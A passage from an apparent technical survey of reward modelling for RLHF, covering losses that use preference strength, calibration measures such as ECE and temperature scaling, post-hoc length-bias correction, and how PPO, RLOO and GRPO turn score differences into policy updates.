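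Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One group trained directly on the preferences, while the other trained first on the helpfulness ratings. That first stage alone produced a regression model that scored 93.0 on RewardBench.

| Loss | RewardBench, preferences only | RewardBench, after regression training |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

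Only the scaled loss improved on the regression model. Extrapolating the change in weights from the regression model to the model trained with the scaled loss raised the RewardBench score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that the margin loss penalises some correct predictions too heavily. If annotators call a response much better and the model scores it 1 higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model scores it 3 lower, the losses are 6.00 and 9.15. The scaled loss therefore penalises serious mistakes more heavily relative to correct predictions. The team also suggests that the scaled loss is less affected by labelling errors, which should be rarer when one response is much better.

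These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the scaled loss is thin. The team chose which checkpoints to report by their RewardBench scores, and differences of about one point could depend on that choice. Without regression training, the scaled loss beat the regular loss by 3.2 points on difficult chat comparisons but lost by 1.9 on reasoning. RewardBench measures only pairwise accuracy, so the scores don't show whether the model learned preference strength correctly.

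The effect on policies is even less clear. With DPO, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, each with a confidence interval of nearly three points either way. The main runs with PPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, all used the best scaled reward model, so we can't tell from them whether the scaled loss leads to a better policy than the regular one.

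### Estimating strength with an ensemble

Most datasets don't grade how strong each preference is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated strength by training ten reward models on the same binary labels, each with the data in a different order. For each pair of responses, they used the average score difference across the ten models as the preference strength, and the spread of those differences as a measure of how much the models disagreed.

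The average estimated strength was negative for about a quarter of the HH-RLHF training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label. GPT-4's judgements tended to match the models' scores. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of pairs near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest.

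The team then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data, sorted by estimated strength. Models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the bottom two tenths improved the results. The strongest tenth wasn't the best training set. Training loss on it fell rapidly to zero, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned superficial patterns. Soft labels improved performance considerably on that tenth, while an adaptive margin, set for each pair from its estimated strength, added little.

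The printed formula for the adaptive margin puts the strength estimate in a separate term outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training because it doesn't depend on the parameters of the model being trained. The accompanying description fits the Llama 2 form, with the margin inside the sigmoid. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also sets margins without human strength labels, using the reward model's confidence, and reports gains in accuracy and on downstream tasks.

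Ensembles seem useful for finding doubtful labels, but they provide little information about preference strength, since Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers estimates made from binary choices. Reversing labels can also erase legitimate disagreement. HH-RLHF mixes two criteria, so a label the ensemble flags as wrong may be right under the criterion the annotator used.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use response times to estimate score differences, with a psychological model of decisions called the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk while someone compares A and B, and its average rate is the true difference in value, $d$. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches an upper barrier at $a$, and B when it reaches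 a lower barrier at $-a$.

This model gives Bradley-Terry choice probabilities, up to a change of scale, along with an average decision time:

$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(2ad), \qquad E[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ad)}{d}$$

Let $Y$ be 1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B. Its average is $\tanh(ad)$, so with the barrier at 1 the difference in value is

$$d = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}$$

Time is most informative when the choice is obvious:

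| Difference in value | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

Telling the last two rows apart from choices alone would take a huge number of comparisons, but the decision time halves between them. In principle, decision times can therefore be used to measure the strength of a preference when nearly everyone agrees and the choices no longer show it.

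A real dataset usually has one noisy time for each pair. The obvious approach is to train a second model to predict the average time $t$, then fit the reward difference $r$ by minimising $(Y - rt)^2$. But any error in the predicted time then distorts the rewards. Sawarni and colleagues first fit a rough reward difference $r_0$, for example with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and then minimise

$$\big(Y - (T-t)\,r_0 - rt\big)^2$$

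The expression inside the brackets equals $Y - Tr_0 + t(r_0 - r)$. When $r_0$ and $r$ are both close to the truth, the last term is nearly zero, so a moderate error in $t$ has little effect. For rewards that are linear in the features, they prove that the variance of the ordinary estimator grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while the variance of their estimator grows only polynomially. They also report that their estimator beat choice-only training on synthetic and semi-synthetic benchmarks, including one based on preferences between images.

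Response times are harder to interpret for text because they include reading as well as deciding, and a long response takes longer to read however obvious the choice. Sawarni and colleagues treat the non-decision time as known in their main analysis, but acknowledge that in language tasks it may depend on the text. They also assume that one reward function fits everybody, after accounting for the features in the data. An annotator who is slow out of caution would look like one with weak preferences.

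### Comparing preferences with each other

Chittepu and colleagues propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, which people may find easier than putting a number on either. If an annotator prefers response A to B more strongly than C to D, the reward model's score difference should be larger for A and B than for C and D. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so these labels can provide information about trade-offs between prompts that ordinary choices lack.

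Their loss uses the weaker pair's score difference as the margin for the stronger pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \text{fixed}(\Delta_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

"Fixed" means training treats the weaker difference as a constant at each step. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by ranking the weaker pair the wrong way round. The team implemented this in DPO and limited the margin to a set range to keep training stable.

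They simulated the labels using the numerical scores in the UltraFeedback dataset, which come from language models. They then tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. The balanced method made each preference the stronger of the two equally often, and the other drew pairs of preferences at random. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the balanced method had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs, about 8 points above the nearest baseline. It even beat a version of DPO that used the actual score differences as margins.

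Random sampling had lower accuracy, but its predicted strengths correlated better with the true ones. It did better on the strongly preferred pairs, and Chittepu and colleagues report that it also produced better responses. The loss may explain these results, because it trains the model directly on a pair only when that pair is the stronger of the two being compared, and random sampling puts strong pairs in that position more often. Random sampling therefore works partly as a loss that gives strong pairs more weight, so it is hard to tell how much the margins contributed.

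### How ResponseRank works

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for signals that are informative only within a group. A choice that takes ten seconds may be quick for one annotator and slow for another, but the order of one person's response times can still indicate which of their preferences are strongest. The method has five steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group, for instance by annotator.
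2. Split large groups into smaller ones where necessary, so that each ranking fits into one training batch and contains no ties.
3. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that the correct score difference is positive.
4. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for instance by putting the fastest choices first.
5. Add an artificial item with a score of zero, the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking.

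The reward model then learns from the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The first item wins against everything in the list, the second wins against everything that remains, and so on. If the $k$ comparisons in a group have score differences $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_k$, from the strongest preference to the weakest, the probability of the ranking is

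$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{\Delta_i}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is the anchor, since $e^0 = 1$. The training loss is $-\log P$.

Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the signal indicates that the first is stronger. If their score differences are 2 and 1, the ranking has a probability of 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the differences are 1 and 2, the probability falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53. The combined Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which comparison has the larger difference.

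The loss uses the anchor to account for the direction of each preference. A negative score difference would put a comparison below the anchor and make the target ranking less likely. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes $e^{\Delta}/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with others that don't.

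Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on synthetic data with simulated response times and annotators who worked at different speeds. It matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. It also recovered the true score differences better, as measured by Pearson Distance Correlation, a metric they introduce. Most of the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the response times. A regression that predicted the times directly did worse than Bradley-Terry because it didn't account for differences in speed between annotators.

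They then tried several signals of preference strength on MultiPref. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer preference pairs. Annotators' own labels of slight or clear preference added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Response times performed poorly. The researchers suggest this is because the recorded times also included the time annotators spent grading and justifying their choices.

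Part of the effect may come from the ranking loss itself. On held-out MultiPref pairs, training with random rankings did better than Bradley-Terry trained for the usual three passes, possibly because the loss reduced overfitting. Random rankings gave no gain on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement on that benchmark probably comes from the agreement signal.

Measuring agreement usually means paying for more annotations, though, because most preference datasets don't have several for each pair. Agreement also isn't the same as strength, as the earlier example of a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority shows.

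Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies only for control tasks, three with simulated robots and one with merging traffic. They used the difference in true reward as the strength signal, which is about as good a signal as one could have. Reward models generally became more accurate and the policies generally improved, but with five runs per setting, the differences were often within the margin of error. These experiments do not show that ResponseRank improves a language model trained with RLHF.

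### Predicting a distribution over quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward model's output instead of adding a strength signal to the comparisons. The model reads a prompt and a response, then assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9. These are the language model's own probabilities for the digits, rescaled to add up to 1, so the design needs no scalar head. If $p_A(s)$ is the probability that A deserves rating $s$, the model's chance that A beats B is

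$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t)$$

Training maximises this probability for the preferred response. Afterwards, a response's score is its average rating, which always lies between 1 and 9.

Binary choices still don't determine the size of the score differences. Suppose response B always scores 5. If response A scores 9 with probability 75% and 1 otherwise, the model predicts that A wins 75% of the time, and A's average score is 2 points higher than B's. If A instead scores 6 with probability 75% and 4 otherwise, the model still predicts that A wins 75% of the time, but A's average is only 0.5 points higher.

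The researchers therefore add labels that classify each response as bad, normal or good, which correspond to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Their first training target only rewarded the model for putting its probability in the correct ranges. It no longer trained the model to separate the two responses within those ranges, so they extended the target to do this as well. Leaving out the extension lowered scores by 1.0–2.9 points on PPE-C, a benchmark of answers with checkable correctness. Developers can also mix these labelled pairs with ordinary ones.

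Without quality labels, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the older models in the comparison. Replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry on the same base model lowered the results by 1.1–2.1 points, which isolates the effect of the loss better than comparing different models does.

Quality labels had mixed effects. They raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PPE-C from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. For the general-purpose data, an AI system had assigned the labels with only simple manual corrections, and the researchers suspect that this introduced errors. With more careful labels for role-playing conversations, the results were more consistent. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models:

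| Method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Distribution over ratings | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Distribution with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

On the mixed data, an ordinary margin did better than the rating distribution without quality labels. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the extra information about quality, whichever loss uses it.

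The quality labels made the scores easier to interpret. In a test on 100 responses that experts had selected as good and 100 selected as bad, the model trained with these labels scored most of the good ones between 7 and 9 and most of the bad ones between 1 and 3. But three levels are a coarse measure of strength. If both responses in a pair are good, the labels don't show whether one is slightly or much better than the other.

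## When are a reward model's scores calibrated?

Papers on reward models use the word "calibrated" for at least four properties:

- Score differences match how often people prefer one response to another. When a difference implies 75%, people choose the higher-scored response 75% of the time.
- Score differences are proportional to true differences in quality.
- Scores are comparable across prompts, so a 4 on a cooking question and a 4 on a coding question mean equally good answers.
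- Scores contain no bonus for a known irrelevant feature, such as length.

In statistics, calibration normally means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. This meaning is easy to confuse with others. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model calibrated if a fraction $s$ of the responses it scores at $s$ are good, but also counts length and style biases as miscalibration. Suppose half the responses scored 0.7 are long and half are short, and 60% of the long ones and 80% of the short ones are good. Overall, 70% are good, so the model meets the definition at this score while overrating long responses.

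A reward model can usually have one of these properties without the others. A model that gives Whitfill and Slocum's spelling and medical pairs the same difference of 4.60 matches the frequencies perfectly, but its differences aren't proportional to quality. Multiplying proportional differences by ten keeps them proportional but breaks any match with the frequencies. Neither property makes scores comparable across prompts, because each prompt can still have its own offset.

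Matching the frequencies of annotators' choices can conflict with removing bias. If annotators favour long responses merely for being long, a model that predicts their choices accurately must favour length too. If scores are exactly proportional to quality, however, a response can't score higher than another response to the same prompt merely for being longer.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of the match with frequencies is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort preference pairs into bins by the probability that the score difference implies for the higher-scored response. In each bin they compare the average implied probability with how often annotators chose that response. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs:

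$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert f_b - p_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $f_b$ is the observed share and $p_b$ is the average implied probability. Suppose a reward model produces only three sizes of score difference on 1,000 pairs:

| Score difference | Pairs | Implied probability | Observed share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
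| 0.4 | 200 | 59.9% | 55% | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 300 | 80.2% | 65% | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| 3.0 | 500 | 95.3% | 75% | 20.3 | 10.1 |

The ECE is 15.7 percentage points, and the model is overconfident in every bin.

A low ECE is limited evidence of calibration. The result depends on where the bins fall, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, and errors within a bin can cancel. If a model implies 75% confidence on both medical and poetry pairs, but people agree with its preference on 95% of the medical pairs and 55% of the poetry pairs, then with equal numbers of each the average agreement is also 75% and the measured gap is zero. Errors that differ between topics in this way can change which policy ranks best.

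### Rescaling overconfident scores

Temperature scaling divides every score difference by one number $T$ before converting it to a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta / T)$$

Developers choose $T$ on labelled pairs kept out of training, usually by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward model frozen. In the table, a difference of 3 implies a probability of 95%, but annotators agree only 75% of the time. A probability of 75% corresponds to a difference of 1.10, so $T$, which divides the scores, should be $3/1.10$, or about 2.7. This changes the three implied probabilities to 53.7%, 62.5% and 75.0%, and reduces the ECE to about 1 point.

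Rescaling a reward model's scores with a single temperature leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, but it can affect a policy trained on those scores because it changes their weight relative to the KL penalty. Rescaling also can't correct calibration errors that differ between topics. If a model is overconfident about poetry and underconfident about medicine, any temperature that improves calibration on one worsens it on the other.

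Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a\Delta + b)$$

With $b=0$, this is temperature scaling with $T=1/a$. When comparing two responses, $b$ should be zero, because swapping their order should turn a probability of 70% into 30%. A non-zero $b$ can reverse the model's preference when two scores are close. For example, if $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, a difference of −0.2 becomes 0.3. Researchers can avoid these reversals by applying the formula to the absolute difference, which gives the probability that the model's original choice is correct.

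### Why training makes the gaps too wide

Training on pairs that each have a single all-or-nothing label tends to make a reward model overconfident. Suppose again that answers with a worked example win three comparisons in four. If the network treats such pairs as alike, the score difference stays at 1.10 because a quarter of the labels favour the other response. But a large network can use incidental details to tell that quarter of the pairs from the rest, fit every label and keep widening the score differences. It then makes confident predictions on new pairs of the same kind and gets at least a quarter of them wrong.

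Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to a classifier trained on perfectly separable classes, which can also drift towards extreme probabilities. They argue that the differences stay finite and meaningful in practice because neural networks are smooth, so they tend to give similar inputs similar outputs. Training for only one pass over the data, as is usual, should also help.

Label smoothing directly limits the difference between two responses' scores, but it applies equally to easy and hard pairs. When 99% of people agree, the correct difference is 4.60, but training on labels smoothed to 0.9 gives 2.11. Label relaxation, a related method, accepts a range of target probabilities, so the model can stay confident on easy pairs.

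Developers can also add a penalty on the size of the difference, such as $\lambda\Delta^2$. For a pair with one label, the gap then stops growing where

$$\sigma(-\Delta) = 2\lambda\Delta$$

A $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives a difference of 2.82, and 0.05 gives 1.63. Penalising the square of the two scores' sum instead pulls their midpoint towards zero but doesn't limit the difference between them, so it doesn't prevent overconfidence. It also doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because the midpoint goes to zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

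With either method, developers still need fresh labels to find out whether they chose the right amount of smoothing or the right penalty.

### Measuring strength separately from confidence

Calibration error mixes two kinds of mistake, since a model can do badly by ranking responses wrongly or by getting the sizes of the differences wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues designed the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to isolate the sizes. If $u$ is the ground-truth reward and $r$ is the reward model's score, the PDC over pairs of items $y$ and $y'$ is

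$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(\lvert u(y)-u(y')\rvert,\ \lvert r(y)-r(y')\rvert\big)$$

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each preference. The correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten has no effect. A PDC of 1 means that the predicted differences increase perfectly linearly with the true ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

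The table shows four invented models on four pairs whose true differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4. In this example, people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those true differences, and each distinct score difference has its own bin.

| Model | Score differences | Pairwise accuracy | ECE | PDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 100% | 10 points | 1 |
| Shuffled | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 100% | 13 points | 0 |
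| Half reversed | −1, 2, −3, 4 | 50% | 34 points | 1 |
| Constant | 2.06 on every pair | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

The stretched and shuffled models have the same accuracy and similar calibration errors. Only the PDC shows that the stretched model has learned preference strength and the shuffled one hasn't. The constant model has perfect accuracy and perfect calibration, but it gives every pair the same score difference, whether the improvement is trivial or large, so its PDC is undefined.

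The half-reversed model shows why PDC can't replace accuracy. It gets two of the four preferences backwards and still scores 1.

On synthetic data, Kaufmann and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley-Terry models had PDCs clearly above zero, so these models learn some preference strength from binary choices. Applying the metric to language is harder because the true rewards are unknown. The researchers suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and using its scores in place of the true rewards when evaluating models trained on smaller samples. This can show which method learns more from limited data, but it can't reveal errors that the large-dataset model shares with the models being evaluated, including the equal scores it would give to the spelling and medical pairs.

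### How well calibrated are current reward models?

Thies and colleagues measured the ECE of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out a category of questions with several correct answers. Each remaining question has four candidate responses, one of them correct. They used the first step of the Plackett-Luce model to convert a model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response, dividing each response's $e^{r}$ by the total for all four. Their appendix omits the exponentials, presumably by mistake, since the formula wouldn't work for negative scores without them. They then pooled the probabilities for all the responses into ten equal-width bins and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often the responses were correct.

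Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting responses that don't address the question, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because quality varies more gradually in safety, whereas one small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

Some of the correlation probably comes from how ECE is calculated. If a model's scores are so far apart that it always gives one response a probability of nearly 100% and the others nearly zero, its ECE is half its error rate. That is 5 points if it is right 90% of the time and 20 points if it is right 60% of the time. Among very overconfident models, higher accuracy therefore lowers ECE even if their probabilities don't indicate when they are likely to be wrong. The benchmark's answer key also can't be used to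 check whether a model's probabilities reflect how often people disagree.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without preference pairs. They took 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations and had a language model infer the user's satisfaction, mostly from the user's next message. WildReward learned to predict four levels of satisfaction, and its score is the expected level, from 1 to 4. These scores were not designed for the Bradley-Terry formula, so the team needed Platt scaling to turn score differences into confidence.

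They fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of the RM-Bench Normal benchmark and measured the ECE on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. The main text doesn't state whether ArmoRM's scores were fitted in the same way. If they weren't, that could explain much of the gap.

This procedure shows that developers can use labelled examples from a benchmark to convert WildReward's score differences into reliable confidence on similar examples. It doesn't test whether the raw scores are calibrated, or whether the same $a$ and $b$ would work on other prompts or on responses from a changing policy. A low ECE is also easy to achieve this way, because setting $a$ to zero and choosing $b$ to match the model's overall accuracy would give every pair the same confidence, with an expected ECE close to zero.

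Another of the team's results is better evidence that score differences are informative. When they kept only pairs with a score difference above 0.2, about half the pairs remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. Accuracy on the whole benchmark was 77.0% or 78.4%, depending on model size, so accuracy on the dropped pairs must have been below about 70%.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores were comparable across prompts. Using 948 responses, they measured how often a response that satisfied its user outscored one that didn't, regardless of which prompts they answered. WildReward did much better than conventional reward models, as expected, since Bradley-Terry training leaves prompt offsets undetermined. But the test labels came from the same dataset as WildReward's training data and a similar labelling process, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the choice of loss.

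### Removing a length bias after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length without retraining the reward model. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They plot scores against length for a large batch of responses and fit a smooth curve, $\bar r(\ell)$, which gives the typical score at length $\ell$. The corrected difference between responses A and B is

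$$\Delta^* = \Delta - \big(\bar r(\ell_A) - \bar r(\ell_B)\big)$$

Suppose response A has 2,000 characters and scores 5.0, while response B has 800 characters and scores 4.2. If typical scores at those lengths are 4.5 and 3.0, the correction changes A's lead of 0.8 into a deficit of 0.7. This method can therefore change pairwise accuracy, unlike temperature scaling. Correcting 300,000 scores takes only 30 seconds on one processor.

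Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. RewardBench scores rose by 2.93 points on average, or 3.11 when the team also subtracted a fixed amount per character. The few models that got worse lost at most about a point.

However, RewardBench overstates the quality of any method that penalises length, because always choosing the shorter response scores 60% on the whole benchmark and 90% on its difficult chat questions. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which leaves reward models with a slight preference for short answers.

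The other tests are more convincing. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank 184 language models, and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Correcting for length brought the rankings closer to the Arena ranking. The corrected rankings usually agreed even better with a version of the Arena ranking that adjusts for length, as we would expect if the correction removes a preference for longer answers that some voters share.

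The team also used corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was roughly 7 to 10 points higher than with the original scores. For one Llama policy, it rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, while the average response shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as the judge and adjusts the win rate for length, so its results depend on an assumption about how much length should count that is similar to the one behind the correction.

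The main objection to the method is that it assumes true quality does not vary with length on average, when a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. Suppose typical scores rise by 0.5 for every extra 100 characters, of which 0.2 reflects useful detail and 0.3 is bias. The curve shows only the total, so the correction removes all 0.5.

Differences between prompts can also distort the curve. If a reward model gives every answer to coding questions a low score, and those answers are long, the curve can slope downwards even if, for each question, the model gives the longer answer a higher score. The correction would then make the bias worse.

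Huang and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality can be related on some sets of prompts, such as those that ask for brevity. They let developers multiply the correction by a constant to remove more or less of the relationship between length and score. Choosing that constant well requires evidence other than the scores, such as human comparisons between padded and unpadded versions of the same answer.

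## Why do score differences matter to the optimiser?

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring response, whether its margin over the runner-up is 0.01 or 10. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as cubing them, would therefore leave every selection unchanged. Developers could ignore preference strength if every use of a reward model worked this way.

### The case for order alone

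Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to preserve order. They call their condition order consistency. For any two distinct prompt-response pairs, the learned reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r$ must satisfy

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive only if both differences have the same sign. When the condition holds everywhere, the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. Sun and colleagues say this is enough for sampling-based optimisation, such as best-of-n, and for contextual bandits, where a system sees a situation and picks one action. They point out that people use neural classifiers for their accuracy even though the classifiers' probabilities are overconfident.

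Nobody observes the true reward, so developers can only check whether a model orders responses the way annotators do. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right more often when the true difference in reward is larger. They then prove that if the labels are nearly always right, a model that agrees with nearly all of them also orders nearly all pairs correctly. For example, if annotators are right at least 99% of the time on every pair and the model matches 99.9% of their labels, the bound guarantees that the model orders 87% of pairs correctly. The bound is loose, but real preference labels are much noisier than this example assumes.

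The argument is sound for best-of-n. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. The highest-scoring response is the best of whichever n the policy produces, so no other reward model could lead to a better choice.

Policy gradient methods maximise the average score, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose responses A, B and C are truly worth 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives B averages 1, which beats the 0.8 from a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. Squaring the scores keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to 1 and 1.6, so the worse policy now looks better. Always giving C would be best under either set of scores, but real policies can't choose freely, because the KL penalty discourages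 moving far from the reference policy and changing the weights to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

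where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. For two responses A and B,

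$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

The arbitrary offset for each prompt cancels, but the size of the score difference stays in the exponent. Doubling every score difference has the same effect as halving $\beta$. So if a reward model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, a developer can compensate by raising $\beta$, which has the same effect as temperature scaling.

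The table shows the optimum for two responses that start out equally likely. The KL divergence is in nats (natural-log units).

| Score difference divided by $\beta$ | Probability of the higher-scored response | KL cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 |

Raising $\beta$ can't correct score differences that are inflated on only some prompts. Take one cooking prompt and one medical prompt, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have a correct score difference of 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy gives the better response a probability of 73% on both prompts, and its total KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.22 nats. If the reward model exaggerates the cooking difference to 3, the total rises to 0.61 nats, and the developer has to raise $\beta$ to about 2.15 to bring it back to 0.22. The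 better cooking response then has a probability of 80%, while the better medical response falls to 61%. Cooking accounts for 88% of the KL divergence, although the two improvements are equally valuable and the reward model ranks both pairs correctly.

### What each algorithm does with the scores

The formula gives the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion with a model that could represent any distribution. Before that point, the policy also depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

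Suppose the policy writes two responses to each of two prompts. The scores are 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 0.01 on the other. The table gives the advantages, which determine how strongly each response's probability changes. For PPO, we assume that the value model predicts each prompt's average score exactly.

| Algorithm | Advantages for scores of 0 and 1 | Advantages for scores of 0 and 0.01 |
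|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −1 and 1 | −0.01 and 0.01 |
| PPO | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.005 and 0.005 |
| GRPO | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.005 for the second. This removes any information about which prompt offers the larger improvement. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, fixing a spelling mistake would count as much as correcting dangerous medical advice, even if the reward model had learned the true values of both. The division would also correct the exaggerated cooking scores, so it removes errors of scale between prompts along with real differences in importance. If a gap of 0.01 is just noise in the reward model, GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a real difference.

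The sizes of score differences still matter within a group. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 give GRPO advantages of −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, while scores of 0, 9 and 10 give −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. The order is the same, but GRPO makes the middle response less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

In GRPO's original form, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. Multiplying every score by ten therefore leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged, unlike in the formula above.

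RLOO preserves differences in scale between prompts, as does PPO if its value model is accurate. Many PPO implementations standardise advantages across the whole batch, which removes the overall scale but keeps the relative sizes of different prompts' advantages.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues explain this with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that a policy is likely to produce:

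$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared score difference between two responses drawn independently from the policy.

The policy gradient for a prompt, leaving out the KL penalty, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the first factor is close to zero almost every time. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gradient can't be larger than the square root of the reward variance times the root-mean-square size of $\nabla\log\pi$.

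A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues show that it can't. When reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the policy stays in a flat region for a long time. They conclude that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

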